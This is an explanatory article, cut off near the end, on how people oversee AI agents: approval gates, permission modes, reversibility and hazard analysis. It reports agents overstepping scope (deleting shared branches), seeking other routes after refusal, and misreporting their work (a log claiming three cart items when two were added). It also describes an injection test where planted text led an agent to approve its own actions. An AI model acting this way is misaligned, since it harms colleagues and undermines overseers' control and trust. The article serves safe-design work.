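# Human-AI teams: choosing where people step in and how risks are shown to them

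## What does a person need in order to supervise an AI system?

Human oversight of AI means people monitor an AI system's work and can correct, stop or override it. The idea is older than AI. Engineers who automated aircraft and chemical plants left a person in the cockpit or control room to handle whatever the automatic system could not. By 1950, psychologists were measuring how long someone in that role can keep paying attention.

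The newer case is the AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. A chatbot's mistake leaves its user with wrong text to read, whereas an agent can delete files, move money or publish private data while its user is looking at something else. The operator is the person who supervises an agent and can stop or correct it, whether or not that person also set the task. With coding agents, the same person commonly sets the task and supervises it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts this as a difficulty in its own right, because the user is trying to get something done and must also judge, step by step, whether the agent's actions are accurate and safe.

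### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, usually Git, which lets several people work on parallel versions of a project, called branches. Some branches exist only on one programmer's machine. Others are on a server the whole team uses, and deleting one there deletes it for everyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a case adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a text pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete every match.

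Suppose the pattern matches fourteen branches, two of which hold a colleague's unfinished work, and the command has not yet run. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, where an agent goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, such as treating a shared branch as the agent's own. Either could lead to this command without malice, and an attacker's planted instructions could produce it too. The operator does not have to work out which of these happened, because the command should not run in any of these cases.

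The pause before the command runs is an intervention point, a moment in an agent's work when a person can approve, refuse, change or take over what happens next. There was an earlier one when the request came in, since the agent could have asked which branches the user meant. How well the operator uses either point depends on risk surfacing, which means detecting a possible harm in an AI system's work and bringing it to the operator's attention. A system can provide one without the other. If a window shows only the raw delete command and a button, the operator can intervene but sees very little of the risk. A line stating that two of the fourteen branches contain a colleague's unmerged work surfaces the risk, but if it appears in a log after the deletion, it is too late for the operator to stop it.

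### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

An operator can supervise the agent in the branch case in several ways. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for the operator to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps working while the operator watches and steps in when something looks wrong. The operator can also review the result after the agent finishes, perhaps using a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, reasons and results.

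A person's influence is harder to judge from these labels than one might expect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses an idea from the theory of computation to model the person as an outside source of answers that a program can pause to consult. The paper counts a consultation as a "real query" only if different answers can lead the program to different results, and it does not count the option of an emergency stop. It calls a system that makes no real queries "trivial monitoring". If the system makes exactly one and the answer is its final output, the paper calls it "endpoint action", and if it makes more than one, with no fixed limit, "involved interaction".

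In the branch example, a yes-or-no prompt for the whole deletion is trivial monitoring, although most people would say it puts a human in the loop. A list of fourteen branches from which the operator picks the ones to delete is endpoint action. An exchange about local or shared branches, what counts as old, and whose work is off limits is involved interaction. "Trivial" is a technical term here, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt can be a crucial safeguard. A refusal may also do more than halt, because some coding agents respond to one by looking for another route. Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety because of what such a design makes possible, but they assume the person keeps giving considered answers.

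Reviewing an AI system's work afterwards is the least disruptive arrangement and suits work that people can undo. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without a separate check because version control allows someone to inspect the changes later. But if an agent deletes shared branches, someone reviewing the run the next day may only learn how a colleague's work was lost. Mitchell and colleagues want people to supervise during the run because, they argue, people who look only at outputs do not reliably catch AI errors.

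### From a risk to an action in time

For the operator to save the two branches, something has to surface the risk, the operator has to notice it, the operator has to judge it correctly, and the operator has to act while the outcome can still change. Each step matters only if the ones before it succeeded, so the probabilities multiply:

P(harm prevented) = P(surfaced) × P(noticed, if surfaced) × P(judged correctly, if noticed) × P(acted in time, if judged correctly)

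In an invented example, the system surfaces 90% of dangerous actions, the operator notices half of those, and the operator judges 80% of the noticed ones correctly. If the agent waits for an answer, the operator is nearly certain to act in time, so the last factor is about 1. The share of dangerous actions stopped is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, or 36%. Almost two thirds get through, even though no single stage looks hopeless. If the agent does not wait, and the operator reaches the stop button in time in only half the cases, the share stopped drops to 18%.

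The multiplication also shows where effort pays. A perfect detector in place of the 90% one would raise 0.36 only to 0.40, whereas getting the operator to notice 80% of warnings instead of half would raise it to about 0.58. Nor can a designer always improve one stage and leave the others alone. Suppose the system achieves perfect surfacing by warning about nearly everything, and the operator, tired of warnings, now notices 30% of them. The product is 0.24, worse than before. (An operator may of course spot a danger that nothing surfaced, which the formula leaves out.)

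Three rates describe how well a human or automated reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that get through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks or flags. Engineers, including Anthropic's, often call the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false alarm rate the false-positive rate. In the example above, the catch rate of the whole arrangement is 0.36, or 36%, far below the 90% that the detector's supplier might quote.

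A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer could catch every dangerous action by blocking everything. Since most actions are harmless, even a low false alarm rate can make most warnings false. If a detector flags 90% of 10 dangerous actions and 5% of 1,000 harmless ones, the operator receives 9 true warnings and 50 false ones. About 85% of the warnings are then false, so an operator could reasonably come to expect that a warning means nothing.

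Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions that Sterz and colleagues (2024) consider necessary and sufficient for effective oversight. The overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Understanding mostly helps the overseer judge a problem, while self-control and power mostly help them act on it. The list does not separately include noticing the problem, though approval prompts may fail most at that step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands and did worse after many prompts, a pattern called approval fatigue. That figure does not separate testers who never noticed the command from those who read it and misjudged it.

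### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses process plants and flight decks to explain why a capable person can do badly at supervising an automated system. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's job is then mostly to check that the automatic system is working and to take over when it is not, and automation makes people worse at both.

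Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for months may have lost this skill, and has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The person also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who is monitoring the system and has to act at once doesn't have that time, and so acts on minimal information.

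Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The plant's owners also ask the operator to check the automatic controller, even though they installed it because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge called this check "an impossible task" when the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than the operator can, because the operator can then only judge whether its decisions look broadly acceptable.

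Only some of this applies to coding agents. The half-hour limit concerns screens where almost nothing happens, while Mitchell and colleagues stress that an agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Time pressure is also often weaker. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and saw the hard cases in systems that cannot just stop, such as an aircraft in flight. An agent that waits an hour before deleting old branches has usually only delayed its user by an hour. The lack of current knowledge does apply, since an operator who has not followed the work sees the delete command without the context needed to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues think the loss of skill applies too, and that long use of agents weakens the abilities that oversight needs. However, they are writing a position paper, and they describe the evidence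 for agents in particular as still emerging.

### Losing track, and going along

In that moment the operator lacks situation awareness, a term from research on how people work with machines. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop in the near future. In the branch case, perception is seeing that the command deletes fourteen branches on the server. Comprehension is realising that other people use that server and that two of the branches are a colleague's. Projection is foreseeing that the colleague will come in tomorrow and find the work gone. An operator who reaches only the first level can still approve the deletion.

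The National Academies attribute the loss of awareness to lapses in monitoring, misplaced trust, poor feedback from the system, and the lower engagement of people who no longer do the work themselves. People also tend to do other things while automation runs, which is often why they wanted it. The committee concludes that greater transparency helps only once the operator's attention has turned to the system, so a better display is not enough by itself.

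Automation bias, a separate failure, is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even against available evidence. Suppose the agent's summary reads "removing 14 stale branches", and the list beside it shows that someone changed two of them yesterday. An operator who approves the removal is trusting the word "stale" over the evidence on the screen. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also point to anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to stay alert to automation bias, though knowing about a bias doesn't guarantee that they will avoid it.

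### Better when it works, worse when it fails

If automation makes people worse at correcting it, more automation should improve performance when things go well and harm it when they go wrong. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by combining earlier experiments. The National Academies quote their conclusion that "more automation yields better human-system performance when all is well" but increases dependence, which can make performance worse when things fail. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees, the harder they fall.

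The analysis covered 18 studies, but few tested real operators in complex workplaces. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope power plant simulator and varied how much of a procedure the software carried out. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and their handling of failures did not show the expected decline.

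In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They argued mainly that the study should have tested a failure of the software assisting the crews. Instead, the software kept working while the crews dealt with a valve that would not close, and software that helps people manage faults may well improve their handling of a fault elsewhere. They also argued that awareness was measured by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings currently were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the predicted pattern. Even so, Wickens and colleagues concede that the size of the effect in complex real work is an open question.

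For the operator of a coding agent, the objection about what failed matters most. In the branch case, the automation itself went wrong by selecting branches it should have left alone, and the nuclear experiment did not test that kind of failure. The older experiments did, but most of their participants were not professionals at work. It is therefore reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect with agents, though its size is unknown.

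The National Academies conclude from this research that AI is least likely to leave people out of the loop when it helps them understand a situation, and most likely to do so when it performs a whole function, from gathering information to acting on it. An agent that lists the old branches with their owners and dates, and leaves the choice to the operator, is close to the safer end of this range. The agent in Anthropic's example performed the whole function, because it listed the branches, selected which to delete and deleted them. Sharing the work between person and machine leaves the person more aware than full automation does, but the committee judges that the gain is generally too small to make up for what the person has lost.

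## Where in an agent's work can a person step in?

A person can correct an agent before it starts, when it proposes an action, while it is running, or after it has finished. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype with public code, has controls for all four, so one run of it makes a convenient example. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an employee who asks the system to book a shuttle to work for the next day.

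A team of agents works behind the interface. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes the plan, assigns each step to a team member and tracks progress. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer reads and converts files. The team list also includes the user, under the name UserProxy, so the Orchestrator can assign a step to the person as it would to an agent.

### Before the work starts

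The Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear enough to plan. If it isn't, the employee sees a question (which pick-up spot, say) and types an answer. The agent hasn't acted yet, so there is nothing to undo, and the delay lasts until the employee replies. But a clarifying question catches a misunderstanding only if the agent detects that there could be one. An agent that takes "old branches" to include those on a shared server, for example, won't ask whether the employee meant them.

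Coding agents already stop to ask fairly often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to seek approval before an action (11%). The agent asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it can partly recognize its own uncertainty. Claude classified the turns, however, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

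Magentic-UI can also ask for help mid-run, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 general-assistant tasks, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had side information about each task, the completion rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although Magentic-UI asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The questions don't account for all of this gain, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks.

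Once the request is clear, a plan review lets the employee approve or correct the intended steps before work starts. In Mozannar and colleagues' version, called co-planning, the employee sees a list of steps in ordinary language and can rewrite them, ask for changes in a message, or have the Orchestrator produce a new plan. Nothing runs until the employee accepts the plan. The employee can put in the correct booking link, for example, or someone buying a charger for a Surface laptop can replace Amazon with Microsoft's own shop. The employee has to read the plan once, which takes little effort for a typical plan of two steps. Longer plans take more effort, and Mozannar and colleagues expect editing long ones to become too much work.

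A person reviewing a plan cannot catch actions that the plan leaves out. One step in Magentic-UI can contain several actions, and an agent can change its approach within a step without going back to the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found agents doing more than the step described. An operator might sensibly accept the step "delete stale branches" but refuse a command that would delete a colleague's work, so accepting a plan should not count as approving every action under it. If the Orchestrator decides during the run that the plan has to change, it replans and asks the user to accept the new version.

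Claude Code has a plan mode. According to Anthropic, only read-only tools run in this mode, and the agent analyses and plans without editing the user's source files. The agent can inspect the project before proposing a plan, which should make the plan more specific than one based on the request alone.

### Approving one action

When the run reaches the booking itself, the employee may get an approval prompt. Magentic-UI's developers label every type of action by whether the user could reverse it. Scrolling a page is always reversible, so it runs without a check. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it. Clicking a button could be either, so a separate language model judges whether the user should decide on that particular click. Mozannar and colleagues call this an action guard.

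The employee sees the proposed action and can answer yes or no. The agent waits for the answer, for a few seconds if the employee is watching and perhaps all afternoon if they are in meetings. This kind of prompt suits a single step that is visibly harmful, such as a booking for the wrong day. It is much less effective against harm that builds up over many innocent-looking steps, and it does nothing about an action that a developer has wrongly labelled as reversible. Yes and no may also be too few options, because an employee who likes the booking but not the seat has no good reply. Some people who tried Magentic-UI wanted a third option.

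### Building a gate that holds

When an agent deletes a branch, the language model only writes a request for a tool call, and an ordinary program around the model carries it out. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The approval step belongs in the harness, which can block the action until a person approves it. An instruction to the model to "ask before deleting" works only as long as the model follows it.

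*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes such a gate as a layer between agents and everything they can touch. The layer checks each proposed interaction against written rules, then allows it, blocks it, changes it (by blacking out a password, for example), or refers it to a person. When it refers an interaction, it pauses the run, shows the person the proposed action and its context, and resumes according to the answer. Luo and Leon-Garcia insist that all access the rules cover has to pass through this layer. A gate on a "delete branch" tool is useless if the agent can also delete the branch from a command line.

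An agent must not be able to approve its own actions. Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI through 24 adversarial scenarios, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent, and none of the attacks worked under the default settings. When they switched off the protections in an experimental version, planted text got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own web interface and approve its own actions. Even without an attacker, an agent may try to bypass approval. OpenAI notes that optimising its coding agent to finish the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

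What exactly does a "yes" authorise? Suppose the agent proposes to delete every shared branch that matches a pattern. If the harness stores only the pattern, and a colleague creates a matching branch while the operator is thinking, the approved command will delete fifteen branches instead of fourteen. A careful gate works as follows:

1. The harness turns the pattern into a fixed list of fourteen names, each with the latest commit (saved version) on that branch, and stores the list under its own identifier.
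2. The operator sees that list, not the agent's description of it.
3. On approval, the harness runs the stored action once. It does not ask the model to write the command again, because the model might write a different one.
4. Just before running, the harness checks that the facts still hold. Git can make a deletion on a server conditional on the branch still being at a stated commit, so if a colleague has added work since, the deletion fails.
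5. If nobody answers within a set time, the request lapses and the action does not run.

Expiry matters because the situation can change between a request for approval and the answer. An operator who returns on Monday to a pile of Friday's requests may approve actions that no longer make sense. If unanswered requests were approved by default, the most dangerous actions could run when nobody is there. The drawback of expiry is that a task left overnight may be no further along in the morning, but a designer can reduce the delay by letting the agent continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Claude Code's dontAsk mode also blocks actions that lack approval, but without a timer. It never shows prompts, and a tool call that needs the user's approval under Anthropic's rules fails.

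An approval can also cover more than the operator intended. Luo and Leon-Garcia have their layer check whether an earlier approval already covers a new action, which saves the operator from answering twice but requires a precise record of what they approved. Limiting an approval's scope is harder when agents delegate. Anthropic warns developers that when an agent runs in one of Claude Code's more permissive modes, every subagent it starts inherits that mode, so relaxing the rules for one agent also relaxes them for agents the person has not seen.

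Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran three example applications 50 times each, injecting faults into half of the runs. A script approved every request so that the runs could finish. The prototype therefore shows that software can intercept and hold an action, but the runs did not test whether a person would have answered the requests well.

### What current products let the operator set

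Anthropic's *permission modes* describes how Claude Code groups its settings into modes, which a user can switch during a session with a keyboard shortcut. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval. The acceptEdits mode approves file operations automatically, plan mode restricts the agent to analysis, and auto mode passes decisions to a separate model. The most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, approves nearly everything. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user's "deny" rules block an action in every mode, including bypassPermissions, and writes to certain protected locations almost always need approval.

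OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has one setting for what the agent can do, called the sandbox mode, and another for when it has to ask for approval, called the approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, and on a user's own computer the operating system typically limits its changes to the current project. The user can have Codex ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. The user can also send eligible approval prompts to a reviewer agent, but requests to operate an application on the user's screen still go to the user.

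Keeping approvals separate from the sandbox is useful because the two controls fail differently. If someone tells Codex never to ask for approval and leaves the sandbox on, they can no longer object to its actions in advance, but the agent still cannot reach the network or the rest of the disk. However, a sandbox does not prevent bad edits inside the project, and a task such as deleting shared branches has to reach outside it. Magentic-UI combines the two controls by running its agents in isolated containers, with a browser that has none of the user's saved logins, and asking before it visits a website outside an approved list.

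### Keeping an action reversible

If the operator can undo an action, they do not have to judge it correctly in advance. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The exact figure is uncertain because Claude made the estimate from single tool calls, often without seeing the system around them. The estimate still suggests that a designer could reserve advance approval for a small fraction of an agent's work.

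Designers can also make that fraction smaller. The usual method is to split an action into a long preparation that doesn't affect the outside world and a short release that does. The agent drafts an email, and a person presses send. A database change runs first on a staging system, a working copy that customers don't use. A coding agent puts its edits on a separate branch, and the team's main version doesn't change until someone merges them. In each case, the operator inspects finished work instead of a proposal before approving the release.

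Deletion can work the same way. Before removing the fourteen branches, the agent could attach a label, which Git calls a tag, to the latest commit of each. The branches disappear from everyone's list, but the work stays on the server, and restoring a branch takes one command. A scheduled job could remove the tags after a month. The operator's approval still matters, but a mistaken approval would confuse a colleague rather than erase two weeks of their work.

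An undo command restores data, but it does not reverse what people or other programs have already done with that data. Reverting a commit that contained a password does not help once someone has copied the password. If merging code automatically releases it to customers, reverting the merge later does not change the fact that they received it. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, such as a shuttle booking with free cancellation until six o'clock.

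A request for approval that arrives after an irreversible step is only a notification. If an agent writes "I have removed 14 branches. Is that all right?", answering "no" does not bring the branches back. A designer can check for this by asking what would change if the operator refused. Notifications are still worth sending as a means of repair, because a colleague who hears about the deletion the same day may have a local copy of the work. But a team that counts them as approvals will overestimate its control over the agent.

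### Interrupting and stopping a run

While Magentic-UI works, the employee can watch the browser live, with a list of actions and a progress bar beside it. They can pause at any time, correct the agent in a message, or use the browser themselves. Being able to interrupt doesn't delay the run unless someone does it, but it depends on a person watching. It suits problems that develop slowly, such as an agent searching the wrong website or repeating a failed step, but not destructive commands, which can finish before anyone has read them.

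Usage data from Claude Code gives some idea of how people interrupt an agent while it works. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic found that users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The share of sessions in which people automatically approved every action also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting are mostly about getting the work done. They wanted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm is not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. The data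 don't measure how many harmful actions went uninterrupted.

An operator needs less skill to abort a task than to correct its output. Chiodo and colleagues make this point about a published catalogue of ten design patterns for human involvement, in which the person can always correct the output but never simply abort the task. They observe that such designs need someone as capable as the machine at the task, when someone who could recognise an error might have been enough.

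Stopping an agent is hard to engineer because the stop has to reach subagents, background programs and scheduled jobs as well as the conversation on the screen. It may also need to revoke the agent's passwords. It cannot recall a message the agent has already sent, and it can also leave work half done. An agent halted after seven of fourteen deletions, for example, leaves the server in a state that nobody planned. Magentic-UI regularly saves its agents' internal state so that a session can resume, but restoring that state does not undo changes the agents have made to a website.

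### Taking over

In a takeover, the operator does the work in place of the agent. In the shuttle example, the employee interrupts the booking, picks a different seat in the agent's browser, and lets the agent carry on. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* presents this as a way to give feedback by demonstration. Taking over also gets the agent past tests designed to block software, such as CAPTCHAs.

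In a well-documented case of failed takeover, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while driving itself. Chiodo and colleagues give the timings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring any action from the employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact. It gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver, who had been looking down since 6 seconds before impact, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her.

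The driver had working controls throughout, but the warning came about 5.4 seconds after the first detection, leaving roughly the time a person needs to react. One crash with an inattentive driver can't establish how long takeovers usually take, but it does show that a takeover control is of very little use if the system does not report its uncertainty until the last moment. Earlier warnings would also have had a drawback, because a car that alerts its driver to every object it cannot classify would produce many false alarms.

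If an agent can pause, its operator doesn't have to contend with the 0.2 seconds but still needs to know what is happening. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early for their shifts for the same reason. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, point out that a user has to find and define a problem before they can take control to correct it. Someone who takes over needs to know the current state of the work, what the agent has already done to the outside world, what it has started or promised, and how to undo those actions. The table gives invented examples.

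| What the operator needs | Branch clean-up, stopped halfway | Shuttle booking, at the payment page |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Seven of fourteen branches are still on the server | Seat 12 is selected and the card form is empty |
| Completed effects | Seven deletions, with names and latest commits | The site has reserved the seat |
| Unfinished commitments | A second clean-up is scheduled for 6 p.m. | The reservation lapses in ten minutes |
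| Ways to undo | A tag restores each deleted branch | Cancellation is free until this evening |

Unfinished commitments are the easiest to overlook because they have not yet produced anything to see. Information about completed effects should come from the affected system rather than from the agent's account of its work. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, the agent's log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser had added only two.

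The person also has to hand control back to the agent. While the employee is choosing a seat, Magentic-UI displays a notice that they are in control and should tell the agent about any changes. If they forget, the agent continues with outdated information about the page. It would be safer for the agent to read the page again before its next action and ask the person about any change it cannot explain.

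### After the work is done

At the end of a run, Magentic-UI shows a final answer and any files it has made. The employee can look through the actions behind each step or ask follow-up questions. For the shuttle, this final verification comes after the booking, so the employee can cancel a booking for the wrong date but not prevent it. Final verification is more useful when the result has not been sent or put to use, as with an unsent report or unmerged code, though the work must then wait for a proper review. A reviewer at this stage can find faults in the result but cannot prevent harm that occurred during the run. Mozannar and colleagues also found that some answers cannot be checked without retracing how the agent reached them.

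Sampling means reading a selection of finished runs. It can't delay those runs or prevent faults in them, so it is useful only for improving later ones. It also often misses rare faults. If 5 of 1,000 runs contain a serious fault and a reviewer reads 50 at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is about 23%, assuming the reviewer recognises it. A team can improve on this by choosing runs linked to suspicious events. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes starting from a security alert on an employee's machine, then using the agent's logs to reconstruct the original request, the approval decisions and the results, with an AI system doing the first reading. This only works if the logs record who approved what, as well as what the agent did.

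### How different arrangements fail

One product can contain several of the arrangements that Chiodo and colleagues distinguish. Magentic-UI's plan editor counts as involved interaction because it allows repeated exchanges. Its yes-or-no prompt counts as trivial monitoring if a refusal only ends the run.

The classes do not measure how hard the person's job is. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner that asks a driver 20 yes-or-no questions. In principle, it could replace them with a single choice at the end from a list of every combination of answers, which would formally give the driver the same influence. But that list would have 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, so only the questions are usable.

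Chiodo and colleagues sort failures by whether they arise in the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, or outside pressures such as law and workplace demands. They expect trivial monitoring to suffer most from failures in the person, who may be tired, inclined to trust the machine, or afraid to halt it. Endpoint action depends on one judgment, so an incomprehensible display or a late notification can ruin it. Involved interaction brings unclear roles, fatigue, and biases that accumulate from one answer to the next. A long exchange can also look like control even when the answers barely alter the result. Chiodo and colleagues inferred these links by reasoning and did not measure them. They first drew the categories from ethics consultations for startups between 2020 and 2022, then compared them with published research.

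They apply all five to the Uber crash. The software could not classify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, the workflow left no time to react, nothing in the car stopped the driver from watching a video, the driver was allegedly watching one, and the law did not hold the company accountable afterwards. A more attentive driver might have braked in time, but other drivers would still have had the same car and the same late warning.

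## Which actions should wait for a person's decision?

A team that can pause an AI's actions for a person's decision still has to choose which actions to pause. Safety engineers start this kind of choice with a hazard analysis. Before anyone relies on a system, they list the ways it could cause harm and look for a way to prevent each one.

### Listing what could go wrong

The list starts with everything the agent can affect, which is often more than its task requires. The agent that cleans up branches can change files on the user's machine and delete work on the shared server. If its password also lets it release software, it can affect customers too. A team that considered only the clean-up would miss that.

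The team then works out how the agent and the operator could each fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a method for this in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. An analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, marks every point where one passes something to the other, and checks each point against a general list of failures. The analyst then adapts those failures to the particular system and traces the causes and effects of each.

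The analyst asks whether people will use the machine's output as its designer intended, or will misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. For the machine itself, the analyst asks how often its output is acceptable, whether the bad outputs follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input can change the output a lot. The analyst also asks how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and whether it degrades gracefully in conditions it was barely designed for.

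Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. Tracing this failure forward shows that the controller may start ignoring the system or may accept its advice without understanding it. Tracing it back shows that the cause could be unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing with small changes in the input. An approval prompt would fix neither cause, since the controller already makes the final decision. Larwood and colleagues do not test whether the method helps analysts find more hazards.

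For each failure, the team also needs to know whether a person could still prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 publicly documented incidents, examines what the people involved could understand, observe, control or repair when the failure arose. A designer can ask the same questions in advance. The table applies them to some invented failures in the branch clean-up.

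| Failure | Who or what fails | Can a person still prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent assumes "old branches" includes shared ones | Agent | Yes, until the command runs |
| The pattern matches a branch that a colleague is using | Agent | Yes, if the prompt shows who changed each branch and when |
| The operator approves without reading the list | Operator | Only if someone else checks, or the team can restore the branches |
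| A deletion makes another program shut down a test server within seconds | Connected system | Only before the deletion |
| The agent prints a password in a public log | Agent | Only if something holds the log back before it appears |

A prompt that lists the branches could help with the first two failures, but it is the wrong remedy for the third, in which the prompt itself failed. Keeping the password out of the agent's reach would be better than asking someone to read every line of the log.

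### The usual criteria

Published sets of criteria for deciding which actions should wait for a person's decision overlap a good deal, and most include reversibility. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, tagging branches before deleting them makes the deletion reversible.

How much harm an action can do is separate from whether it can be reversed. Nobody can recall a sent email, but a small spelling mistake in one hardly matters. A change to a shop's payment page is easy to reverse, but the shop may lose thousands of dollars first.

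An action that affects other people needs more caution than one that affects only the operator. An operator can reasonably risk their own files, but a colleague whose files are at risk hasn't agreed to that. The operator may also not know what the colleague would lose, in which case the request for approval should go to the colleague.

Uncertainty is harder to use to decide when an agent should ask for help. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents to contact people, has an agent request help when its confidence in the next action falls below a set threshold. The agent also requests help before irreversible actions and when it is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps. Like a clarifying question, the confidence threshold doesn't help when the agent is confidently wrong.

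An agent that knows it is uncertain can sometimes find the answer without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the choice between searching and asking by comparing the penalty for one more search with the chance that the search makes the question unnecessary. In its worked example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8 units, and after six if it is 60. The branch agent could look up who last changed each branch before interrupting anyone, but no search of the server will reveal which branches the user had in mind.

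If the agent has never taken an action in this setting, there is no record to judge it by, which is a reason to let a person decide. Novelty is a weak reason on its own, since opening an unfamiliar file is new but usually harmless.

Finally, the user may not have authorised the action. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent finds that deleting it is quickest. The deletion is small and reversible, but the user asked for something else, so the agent should check. If the user had typed the exact deletion command, they would already have made the decision, and asking again would mostly waste their time.

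Some actions meet these criteria but can't wait for a person's decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the available time is shorter, the designer can't rely on a person to approve each action and must either automate the action under other safeguards or not automate it at all.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns criteria like these into a sorting procedure. Rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides whatever is left. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, and categories that are too fine make the rules hard to maintain. In Magentic-UI, a model judges doubtful cases using instructions with examples, which require approval for sending an email, submitting a form or making a purchase, but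 not for an ordinary web search. Mozannar and colleagues also instruct the model to require approval whenever it is unsure, which is cautious but interrupts the user more often.

### When a stop pays

An expected-loss calculation can compare that drawback with the harm a stop prevents. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful action runs. The operator stops a share h of harmful actions (the catch rate) and wrongly refuses a share f of harmless ones. Each review adds a loss c in time and delay, and each wrongful refusal adds a loss D.

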